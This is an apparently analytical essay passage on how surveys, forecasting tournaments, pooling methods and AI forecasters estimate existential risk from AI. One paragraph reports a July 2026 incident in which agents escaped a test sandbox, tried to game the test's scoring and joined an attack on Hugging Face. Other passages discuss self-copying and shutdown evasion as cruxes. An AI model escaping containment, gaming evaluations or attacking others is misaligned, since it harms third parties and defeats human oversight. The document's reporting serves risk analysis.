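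Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had good reason not to rely on the mean, because they were asking whether humanity is alone in the universe. The average number of civilizations per galaxy can be large even if most galaxies have none, so it doesn't settle whether other civilizations exist. But for a single decision about AI, the average over the possible worlds is what matters.

The mean also depends on how the uncertainties are related. In the example, the five steps vary independently. If they move together, with all five at 10% or all five at 90%, the mean rises from 3.1% to 29.5%, although each step still averages 50%. The steps in AI risk could be related in a similar way, because if safe systems are hard to build, unsafe ones may also be hard to notice and stop. The essay states that its conclusion holds only under particular assumptions about the structure of the risk, including that every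 step has to happen.

The spread does matter when people can find out more before they act. Suppose research could reveal which of the 32 combinations the world is in. People would then buy the 10-unit precaution only in the six combinations where the risk is above 1%. The precaution would cost 1.9 units on average, and the remaining risk in the other 26 combinations would add an expected loss of 2.5, for a total of 4.4 units instead of 10. The research would therefore be worth up to 5.6 units. This is why the essay is right to recommend that funders spend much more on finding out whether humanity faces a high risk or a low one. It suggests starting with the probability that alignment turns out to be easy.

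## Surveying experts and forecasters

Researchers can ask many people the same question to find out whether an estimate like Hinton's 10–20% or LeCun's 0.01% is typical. They have surveyed thousands of AI researchers, as well as smaller panels that include superforecasters, generalist forecasters with a measured record of high accuracy. The median answers range from about 0.1% to 20%, and much of that variation comes from differences in what was asked and who answered.

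### What AI researchers answer

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run a series of surveys since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports on the third, from October 2023. The researchers looked for everyone who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals in 2022, found 20,066 email addresses, and offered $50 for taking part. Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 2,778 (15%) responded.

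About half of the respondents estimated how probable it is that progress in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". That is close to the usual meaning of existential catastrophe, and the question set no time limit. The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, gives the spread: the middle 90% of the researchers' answers ran from 0% to 70%. (Kauk also put the question to 241 language models, whose median is the 10% in the title.)

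Other respondents, chosen at random, saw one of two variants of this question. Nearly everyone also answered a broader question, on the assumption that machines will at some point do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI progress causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
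| Humans' inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The long-run impact of such machines is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI progress could end in extinction or disempowerment, so the outcome in the third row can't be more probable than the one in the first. Yet the third row's mean is 3.2 points higher and its median is twice as high. Different people answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but a gap that large between random groups is unlikely to be chance (it is about 2.7 times its standard error). The same pattern appeared in 2022. The longer wording probably makes the outcome feel more likely by giving people a story to imagine.

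The last row has the lowest mean of the four, 9%, even though its question assumes that the machines exist and "extremely bad" could cover more than extinction and disempowerment. Both differences should push the answers up. But respondents had to divide 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad, and having to leave room for good outcomes may have lowered the probability they gave to the worst one. Across the four rows, the mean more than doubles with the wording, from 9% to 19.4%, among people from the same pool.

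Grace and colleagues found an even larger effect when they asked about timing. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could outperform humans at every task by 2047, but did not give a 50% chance for every occupation until 2116. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the researchers doubt that their respondents are accurate forecasters across the whole range of questions.

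In the 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

With a response rate of 15%, the results could also be skewed by who chose to respond. After Grace (2024) presented the results of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* online, a commenter objected that researchers who aren't concerned about AI risk may not have opened the survey, and would have given different answers. Grace and colleagues had tried to prevent this by describing the topic only vaguely in their invitations. They also looked for signs of response bias and found none that would change the results much. If all the nonrespondents had answered 0%, the mean would have been about 2.4% instead of 16.2%, still hundreds of times LeCun's figure, but the median would have been zero.

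AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to the Hungarian outlet Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), invitations went to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023, the response rate was 10%, and the analysis included 1,580 respondents. On the general question, the median had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%.

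The median estimate rose from 5% to 10% in fourteen months, which exaggerates how much more worried AI researchers became. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump this far when the share of respondents who say 10% or more goes from a little under half to a little over half. Across the three extinction wordings, the share who gave at least 10% was between 41% and 51% in 2023, depending on the wording, and 51% in 2024. The mean answer to the general question rose by only about two percentage points.

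Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles of the later survey as 1%, 10% and 25%, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything. The respondents do disagree on a number, but a lower quartile of 1% means that about three quarters of them gave at least 1%, so only a minority think the risk is negligible.

Researchers can publish on machine learning without studying its dangers, so it is unclear how much their opinion should count. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), many AI experts have had little exposure to the core concepts of AI safety. Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher estimates. The arguments may convince people who study them, or people who already worry may be more likely to study them. A survey taken at one moment can't distinguish between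 these explanations.

Portfolio also reports a warning from the 2024 survey's organizers that their sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which the organizers drew names. People who give a high estimate of existential risk may not consider it their main concern. Portfolio describes a different study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their primary concern in response to an open-ended question.

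Choosing respondents by their interest in the subject changes the result far more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey that asked the audience of an event at Harvard University a version of the general question. Before the event, their mean estimate was 50.5%, about three times the AI researchers'. The audience chose from ranges instead of typing a number, and answered more than two years after the researchers did, but the most likely reason for most of the gap is that people who fear AI go to events about its dangers.

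### Experts against superforecasters

Surveys like these record what people think on their own, usually in a few minutes. The Forecasting Research Institute wanted to know whether people would agree if they had months to hear each other's reasons. Its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 forecasters, 89 of them superforecasters and the rest mostly experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or other dangers.

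The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed their forecasts in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, and after that in mixed teams. In the last stage, each team read another team's reasoning and could revise its forecasts again.

At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Extinction was defined as a fall to fewer than 5,000 people. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, the medians were 12% and about 2.1%. The experts' median was nearly six times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and about eight times for extinction, so most of the disagreement was over whether AI would cause mass death at all. The gap remained after months of debate, with prizes for persuasive reasoning.

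The Forecasting Research Institute followed this with a smaller project to find out why. In April and May 2023 it recruited eleven people who were sceptical about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven who were concerned, all of them experts in the field. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and other members of the effective altruism movement had recommended the concerned participants. For eight weeks the participants read, wrote and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

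The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 25% at the start and 20% at the end. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said the discussions weren't the reason they changed their estimates. Each group could summarize the other's case well, so their disagreement wasn't simply a misunderstanding.

The two groups also largely agreed that powerful AI was coming. The median forecast in each group was about a 90% chance that, by 2100, AI would outperform humans at cognitive tasks in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. Dividing each group's risk estimate by 90%, to get the risk if such AI arrives, raises 20% to about 22% and 0.12% to 0.13%. Nearly all of the gap therefore comes from what people expect to happen after it arrives.

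The concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics' median date was 2450. The sceptics doubted that AI would soon far surpass humans in every relevant respect, that it would often develop goals that lead to extinction, and that killing everyone would become easy even for an advanced system. They also expected society to respond better to the danger. These disagreements arose because the sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group began from the large animals that died out when a more intelligent species arrived. These are the rival reference classes from Freitas-Groff's table, and after eight weeks of discussion the groups still did not agree on which was better.

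The two groups disagreed much less when they considered a longer period and a wider range of outcomes. The participants also estimated the chance that within a thousand years AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. The concerned group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. A sceptic who puts the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12% may therefore still believe that AI has a substantial chance of doing humanity great harm some day, or even that it probably will.

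#### Questions that could change people's minds

The participants' main task was to find cruxes, meaning questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. Such a finding would make the sceptics more worried, because they distrusted theoretical arguments but were willing to learn from demonstrations. The concerned group would be reassured if no such finding had been made by 2030.

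Even so, the Institute expected the answer to one of the top cruxes to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 points out of 22.7 for the median pair. Probability theory explains part of the difficulty. Let X be the catastrophe and E some event that people could observe earlier. Then

P(X) = P(X if E) × P(E) + P(X if not E) × P(not E)

The last term can't be negative, so P(X if E) can be at most P(X) divided by P(E). Suppose a sceptic gives the catastrophe a 0.12% chance and the finding about dangerous abilities a 20% chance. If the finding comes, she can consistently raise her estimate of the catastrophe to at most 0.12%/0.20, or 0.6%. Only an event to which she now gives a 0.6% chance or less could raise it to 20%, and a question about an event she considers that unlikely isn't very useful for planning.

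An event somewhat like that crux has since happened. The Czech site SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that in July 2026 about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents joined an attack on the company Hugging Face, after agents in a cybersecurity test had escaped from their isolated environment. The agents were mostly trying to find out how the test was scored and to trick it. The incident shows that agents can get past their limits, though copying themselves indefinitely or resisting shutdown would go much further.

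The Institute didn't ask how the cruxes were correlated, so it doesn't know how far people would change their minds if several of the events happened. If AI seeks power, it can probably also write and deploy other AI systems, so a forecaster shouldn't treat the two discoveries as independent evidence. A related project at the Institute uses conditional trees, which account for such correlations more naturally. AI experts choose an informative early event, estimate the probability of catastrophe if it happens and if it doesn't, and then look for the next informative event on each branch.

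#### Reading the failure to agree

In the comments below the Institute's summary, one reader defended the concerned group's reliance on long theoretical arguments. Sceptics can point out that no technology has ever wiped humanity out, this reader argued, but anyone who expects a break with that record has to explain why, which naturally takes several steps. Another reader accepted this but thought it didn't help, because complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong. If an argument couldn't raise the risk estimates of a group of people with excellent forecasting records even to 1% or 2%, the second reader saw that as a very strong sign that it wasn't good enough.

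The second reader has a point, but it is weakened because the Institute chose participants who strongly disagreed. A superforecaster already convinced by the arguments wouldn't have ended up among the sceptics, whose starting median of 0.10% was well below the 0.38% of the tournament's superforecasters. The experiment shows that eight weeks of discussion won't convert committed sceptics or worriers, which is a weaker result than an argument failing to persuade a neutral audience.

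One of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. That may be sensible deference, but it could also keep a whole group from changing its view because everyone is waiting for someone else to change first.

### Catastrophes that depend on the speed of AI

The experts in these studies often had different futures in mind when they gave their numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute asks about some of those futures separately in its newer Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in regular rounds. The Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* presents the ninth round, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The main question concerns a global catastrophe directly caused by AI, in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years.

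| Median expert's forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Slow progress here means that AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers by 2030. Rapid progress means that it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by then. Optimistic and pessimistic forecasters agreed that speed matters because faster progress leaves governments and everyone else less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and frighten people into taking precautions.

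Without either condition, the experts' estimate for 2050 was 2%, which the Institute contrasted with Amodei's 25%. If progress can only be slow or rapid, a forecaster who puts the risk at 1% with slow progress, 5% with rapid progress and 2% overall must give rapid progress a 25% chance, because 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 5% = 2%. This describes the panel only roughly, since the median answers to different questions may come from different people. But it shows that someone who agrees with the experts about the risk at each speed can reach a higher overall estimate, up to 5%, by being more confident that progress will be rapid.

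If AI progresses rapidly, the experts give a 15% chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100, and the median expert attributes about two thirds of that risk to AI. If progress is slow, AI's share is about 30%.

The superforecasters on the panel gave a median probability of 70% to an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The experts' median was 62% and the public's was 35%. This counts against the idea that superforecasters give low probabilities of extinction merely because they dismiss dangers from AI. They expect serious accidents and attacks, but think these are very unlikely to lead to human extinction.

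### A much lower bar for catastrophe

Another study from the same months, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gives far higher numbers for what its experts called catastrophic harm. Researchers at the MIT AI Risk Initiative questioned 272 international experts using the Delphi method, in which panel members answer the same questions more than once and see a summary of the group's answers in between. This lets them reconsider their answers without having to face a dominant colleague.

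The experts considered 24 kinds of risk, such as weapons, cyberattacks, unemployment and the concentration of power. They gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of doing catastrophic harm over the next five years if developers and governments carried on as usual. Harm counted as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion.

A million deaths is about one eight-hundredth of what LEAP requires, and in the MIT study financial losses alone were enough. Losses of $100 billion are conceivable even without a single major disaster. The FBI received reports of nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, and LEAP's median expert expects $70 billion in 2031 if AI progress is rapid. Someone could therefore put the probability of this sort of harm at 10% or more while holding almost any view about extinction.

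The press has also merged the separate estimates. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reported that the experts saw a 10% chance that AI would cause catastrophic harm in the next five years. But the experts gave at least 10% to each of 18 kinds of harm. If the 18 were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%. They are surely not independent, because a failure of AI governance would make many of them more likely at once. Still, 10% is the lowest possible total, and it would require all 18 harms to always occur together.

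When the experts assumed that people would take practical steps to reduce the risks, only five of the 24 kinds of risk stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralization of power. All 24 stayed above 5%.

### Why the studies disagree

Lining up the results makes the differences in the questions easier to see.

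| Study | Who answered | Event | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | AI researchers | extinction or similar disempowerment | no limit | median 5% |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | AI researchers | extinction or similar disempowerment | no limit | median 10% |
| Persuasion tournament, 2022 | AI experts; superforecasters | extinction | by 2100 | medians 3%; 0.38% |
| Adversarial collaboration, 2023 | concerned experts; sceptics | existential catastrophe | by 2100 | medians 20%; 0.12% |
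| LEAP, 2026 | AI experts | over 10% of people die within five years | by 2100 | medians 2% if AI progress is slow; 10% if rapid |
| MIT Delphi study, 2026 | AI experts | for example, a million deaths or $100 billion lost | five years | at least 10% for each of 18 risks |

Estimates in different rows can differ for several reasons at once. Studies that changed only one factor give the fairest measure of its effect. In the tournament, AI experts gave a catastrophe four times the probability they gave extinction. In LEAP, the same experts' forecast for 2100 was five times as high when they assumed rapid instead of slow progress. The choice of respondents can matter much more. The tournament's experts and superforecasters differed by a factor of eight on the same question, and the final estimates of the two groups in the adversarial collaboration, chosen because they disagreed, differed by a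 factor of about 170.

AI Impacts counts disempowerment as well as extinction, so part of the difference between its results and the tournament's comes from what was asked, not from how pessimistic respondents were. LEAP counts only mass death within five years, so someone who mainly fears a gradual loss of control could consistently answer 1% in LEAP and 30% in AI Impacts.

The studies also differ in how much respondents deferred to each other. A researcher who answers the AI Impacts survey alone gives a nearly independent impression. Participants in the tournament and the Delphi study saw what others thought before giving their final estimates, so those estimates are closer to all-things-considered views.

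The case for trusting superforecasters is that they have been right more often than other people on questions that have resolved. Others may trust AI experts more because they understand the systems, and because skill at predicting next year's elections may not extend to the end of the century. However, most AI researchers haven't studied catastrophes, and the concerned experts were recruited partly through a network of people who were already concerned.

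(Small, quick polls keep appearing as well. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* describes one by Cybernews in October 2026, in which more than four in ten of 103 AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an AI catastrophe this century. That is roughly the share in the AI Impacts surveys, but with so few respondents the agreement might be luck.)

### Turning many estimates into one

When 1,321 AI researchers estimated the risk in a 2023 survey, their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16%, so either figure can be accurately reported as the researchers' estimate. Forecasters also average estimates using the geometric mean of odds, which can give a very different number from both.

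Suppose five forecasters put the probability of catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 60%. The mean is their sum divided by five, or 17.2%. The median is the middle value, 5%. For the third average, we first convert each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), which gives about 0.001, 0.0101, 0.0526, 0.25 and 1.5. We multiply the five odds together and take the fifth root:

pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × o₃ × o₄ × o₅)^(1/5) ≈ 0.0457

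Converting back with o/(1 + o) gives a probability of 4.4%.

The three averages are sensitive to different forecasters. In the second row below, the most optimistic forecaster says one in a million instead of one in a thousand. In the third, the most pessimistic says 95% instead of 60%.

| Forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20%, 60% | 17.2% | 5% | 4.4% |
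| 0.0001%, 1%, 5%, 20%, 60% | 17.2% | 5% | 1.1% |
| 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20%, 95% | 24.2% | 5% | 7.1% |

The mean depends mostly on people with high estimates, and it barely changes with how low the optimists' estimates are. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, the overall mean was 18.2%. The 49% of respondents who gave less than 10% account for at most 4.9 percentage points of that, and the rest account for at least 13.3.

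That isn't necessarily a mistake. If I believed that one of the five forecasters was right but didn't know which, my probability should be the mean of theirs, for the same reason that the mean was the right average over the 32 combinations of steps. A one-in-five chance that the risk is 60% gives me a risk of at least 12%, even if the other four are certain that nothing will happen.

The geometric mean of odds makes more sense if all five are making rough measurements of the same thing, with errors that multiply the odds up or down. Also, if a new discovery triples everyone's odds, the pooled odds triple too, so it doesn't matter whether we pool the forecasts before or after the news. The order does matter with the mean of the probabilities. Tripling the odds of the pooled 17.2% gives 38%, while tripling each person's odds and then taking the mean gives 28%.

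Its weakness is its sensitivity to differences between tiny probabilities. Few people can say how a risk of one in a thousand would feel different from one in a million, but in the example that difference cut the pooled estimate by three quarters. A single forecast of 0% or 100% sets the result to that value regardless of the other forecasts. The AI Impacts answers include both, so an analyst has to replace them with less extreme numbers before calculating, and the choice of replacements affects the result.

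The median avoids all of this because it ignores how far out the extremes are. It is the best of the three for describing what a typical AI researcher thinks, but it has a defect as a guide to action. If 51 of 100 experts said 1% and 49 said 90%, the median would be 1%, and a government that acted on it would be disregarding nearly half of the experts.

None of the three methods determines how much weight each forecaster deserves. Counting everyone equally is itself a judgment, and a strange one when the organizers have picked the groups. In the adversarial collaboration, the final medians were 20% for the concerned group and 0.12% for the sceptics. Equal weights give a mean of about 10% and a geometric mean of odds of 1.7%. If someone trusts the sceptics' record and thinks they are nine times as likely to be right as the concerned group, her probability is 0.9 × 0.12% + 0.1 × 20%, or 2.1%.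 That is more than seventeen times the sceptics' median, even though she strongly favours their view.

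## Checking forecasts that cannot be scored

Nobody can settle a disagreement about human extinction by waiting for the result, as they can with an election, so researchers look for indirect signs of who is likely to be right. They pay forecasters to predict each other's answers, check how accurate forecasters are on questions that resolve sooner, and have recently started asking AI systems with forecasting records for their own estimates.

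### What a scoring rule does

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. The most common one, the Brier score, is a squared difference:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. Someone who gives rain a 30% chance scores 0.09 if the day stays dry and 0.49 if it rains. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time.

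The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters can expect their best score by stating what they really believe. If a forecaster believes that the probability is q but announces p, her expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

She can't change the last term, and the one before it is zero only if p equals q. If she believes 10%, her expected score is 0.09 if she says 10%, 0.10 if she says 0%, and 0.13 if she says 30%. Other rules that look just as sensible don't make honesty the best strategy. If the rule used the distance between p and o without squaring it, her expected score would be 0.18 for an honest 10% but only 0.10 for 0%, so she would do better by pretending to be certain.

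The Brier score doesn't reward honest forecasts of human extinction, because nobody would be left to calculate the score if extinction happened. If humanity survives, a forecaster who gave extinction a probability of p scores p², and lower scores are better. A forecaster who cares only about her score should therefore report 0%, whatever she believes.

Survival also tells us very little about who was right. A forecaster who said 1% would score 0.0001 and one who said 5% would score 0.0025. Put in terms of evidence, the first gave survival a 99% chance and the second gave it 95%. If we trusted them equally beforehand, survival should raise our confidence in the first from 50% to 51%. Humanity would have to survive 56 such periods, each with a fresh and independent risk, before the odds in her favour reached ten to one. (Very high forecasts are easier to test. Anyone who gives extinction by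 2100 a 99% chance will look badly wrong if there are people around in 2101.)

If a catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity, survivors could score the forecasts, but too late for the decisions the forecasts were meant to inform.

### Paying forecasters to predict each other

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to reward accurate forecasts without knowing the outcome. An organizer recruits forecasters with strong track records, divides them into two teams that can't communicate, and pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. A forecaster who expects the other team to research the question carefully and report what they find can best predict that team's median by giving their own best estimate of the truth.

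The payment rule does not by itself require anyone to do the research. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who are asked how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize if their answers match. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case they win, and none of them gains by changing their answer alone. The lazy solutions disappear if Bob and Charlie know that at least one person in the group always works hard, and if everyone believes that hard work leads to the same answer.

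Karger and colleagues also discuss how participants might go wrong. A forecaster has a reason to copy the others' optimism even if she thinks it excessive, and to ignore information she has read but they haven't. Large teams make it less likely that only one side has the information. If each of 50 people on the other team independently has a 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. Friends on opposite teams could agree on their answers in advance, so the organizer has to keep team membership secret.

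In June 2021 Karger and colleagues tested the incentive on 1,284 members of the public, who forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, such as Covid cases, temperatures and oil prices. One group could win money for a good Brier score, another for forecasts close to those of a panel of superforecasters, and a control group took part in a random prize draw. The table shows their errors on a standardized scale, where more negative numbers mean greater accuracy.

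| What the prize depended on | Median error | Median time spent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | −0.34 | 37 minutes |
| The real outcome | −0.53 | 41 minutes |
| The superforecasters' answers | −0.52 | 44 minutes |

People paid to predict the superforecasters' forecasts did essentially as well as people paid to predict actual outcomes. On a second measure, which also covered how uncertain participants were, the first group did slightly worse, though still better than the control group.

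*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), which reviews the experiment, notes that the result supports less than it seems to, because ordinary participants were predicting experts, whereas the proposal is for two skilled teams to predict each other. The superforecasters on the panel were also competing for the best Brier score, so their answers were scored against real outcomes within four weeks. Teams forecasting extinction could be scored only against each other's answers.

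The assumption that careful people will reach the same answer is also false for AI risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave extinction from AI by 2100 a 3% chance and the median superforecaster 0.38%, even after months of discussion. If a prize rewards matching the other team's forecast, an expert who believes 3% but knows the other team is made up of superforecasters should write down something close to 0.38%. She would win the prize, but the organizer would learn only what she thinks superforecasters believe. Two teams that share a mistake can also match each other perfectly and still be wrong.

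Asking people to predict another group's forecasts can check whether they understand views they reject. An expert who accurately predicts the superforecasters' median must understand something about how they think. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) recommends using this method alongside ordinary accuracy scores, and not only for probabilities. Forecasters could also predict how others will judge the quality of an explanation or the effect of a measure to reduce the risk.

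### Checking the questions that do resolve

The tournament also included questions with early deadlines. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by 2025. Four of them concerned AI progress, and both groups had expected much less progress than occurred. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

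| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on all four. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But the same few language models produced all of them, so they are closer to one independent result than to four. The Olympiad result alone favours the experts by less than 4 to 1.

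Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. The experts' greater optimism about technology made them less accurate on some questions. For example, they expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50.

The Institute then checked whether the most accurate participants had given higher or lower probabilities of catastrophe by 2100. The correlations between short-run accuracy and the long-term risk estimates were all close to zero, so these results don't support either the AI experts' high estimates or the superforecasters' low ones.

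A weak test could also explain the lack of a correlation. Many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, so forecasters had few chances to demonstrate skill. Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including some about AI on which forecasters disagreed more sharply. For example, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists, while experts gave 9%.

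Later forecasts show the same error about AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with actual progress over the previous eighteen months. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts had done somewhat better. Only the heads of AI companies had mostly overestimated it, and only slightly. For example, superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd chose the comparisons himself, and many of them track one underlying trend, but he also reports his own errors. In 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and by September it had reached 94%.

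### From progress to catastrophe

Superforecasters should probably raise their estimates of the danger somewhat, but the accuracy results don't justify closing most of the gap.

The LEAP experts' median forecast of an AI catastrophe by 2050 was five times as high for rapid AI progress as for slow progress. Someone who shares that view and was certain that progress would be slow should multiply her estimate by five if progress turns out to be rapid. That change is small compared with the 170-fold gap between the estimates of the sceptics and the concerned experts in 2023. The two groups disagreed mainly about what would happen after powerful AI arrived, which an AI's score on a mathematics test can't show.

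People can also be wrong about what AI systems can do and right about the consequences. Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and so far there have been none. The capabilities arrived early and these effects did not. A superforecaster could reasonably say that she underestimated the technology but was right that the world changes slowly, which is the main reason she gives a low probability of catastrophe. (The effects may of course just be late.)

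The experts may also have done better because they entered the field expecting it to succeed. That optimism would look perceptive in any field that took off, but it would have looked naive in hydrogen, which didn't. If so, the experts' better forecasts of AI progress reflect enthusiasm as much as insight, and give little reason to trust their forecasts of extinction.

The most useful early questions are about the dangers themselves. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the Institute's research director, gives numbers for one such crux, whether testers would find that AI systems can copy themselves and evade shutdown. The sceptics in the 2023 debate gave this finding roughly a 1% chance by 2030, and would raise their probability of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if it occurred. Their forecast of the finding can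 be checked by 2030. Even after such a finding, their probability of catastrophe would be one-twentieth of the concerned group's.

### The trouble with very small probabilities

Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions such as whether a government would fall or a price would rise, where most of the interesting probabilities lie between a few per cent and 95%. Their records provide much less evidence about whether they can distinguish 1% from 0.1%.

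Suppose a forecaster has given many events a one-in-a-thousand chance, and we suspect that such events really happen one time in a hundred. About 300 of these events in a row would have to not happen before we could reject that suspicion with reasonable confidence, and few forecasters have answered that many such questions. Forecasters also have hardly any reason to take care with these probabilities when they are graded by the Brier score. If the event doesn't happen, a forecast of 0.1% adds a penalty of a millionth of a point, and a forecast of one in a million adds practically nothing.

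Karger told Rodriguez that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains", and that the tournament's figures could be too high or too low. The answer format is one known problem. In follow-up work, members of the public gave far lower estimates of extinction risk when they answered in odds, such as "1 in 10,000", than when they answered in percentages. People tend to give percentages as whole numbers, and the smallest whole number above zero is 1%. Someone who thinks extinction is about as likely as winning a lottery has to write several zeros after a decimal point, and may well put 1% or 2% instead.

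The lower answers may not be correct, because a question that offers "1 in 10,000" as an example may push people towards large denominators, just as percentages push them towards 1%. This suggests that many people have no settled belief about such a small probability, and that their answers depend heavily on the format. Public surveys are probably the most vulnerable to this problem. The superforecasters' 0.38% shows that they were at least willing to answer below 1%. But the problem could also affect AI researchers, a quarter of whom gave 1% or less in the 2024 AI Impacts survey, because some of those who wrote 1% may have meant "almost certainly not".

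### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems don't get tired, so a researcher can ask them hundreds of questions every week. The Forecasting Research Institute's dashboard, the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), uses the four highest-scoring eligible models on an index of general capability, with at most one from each model family. At the launch in September 2026, these were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Each model chooses its own web searches, reads what it finds, and submits its probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources. The dashboard shows the median of the four models' probabilities, with equal weights.

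The main question is about a global catastrophe with AI as its immediate cause. LEAP's human experts answered a similar question a few months earlier.

| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four AI models, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| LEAP experts, May–June 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |

The models' median forecast for 2050 is three times the experts', but the models' forecasts differ. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, Opus 5 gave 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%. The four forecasts are also related, because OpenAI made two of the models and Anthropic made the other two.

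The dashboard also shows how the forecasts depend on AI progress. Each model predicts the best score that any AI system will have on the capability index in six months, then estimates the risk assuming that score is high. When the assumed score was at the 75th percentile of the model's own prediction, the estimated risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 1.42 times as high, which would raise 0.47% to about 0.67%. These conditional forecasts deserve extra caution. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that when the Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones, and that experts thought they were still behind the best humans. The Institute now plans to study a related skill, predicting what an action will cause, in a computer strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one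 thing and see what happens.

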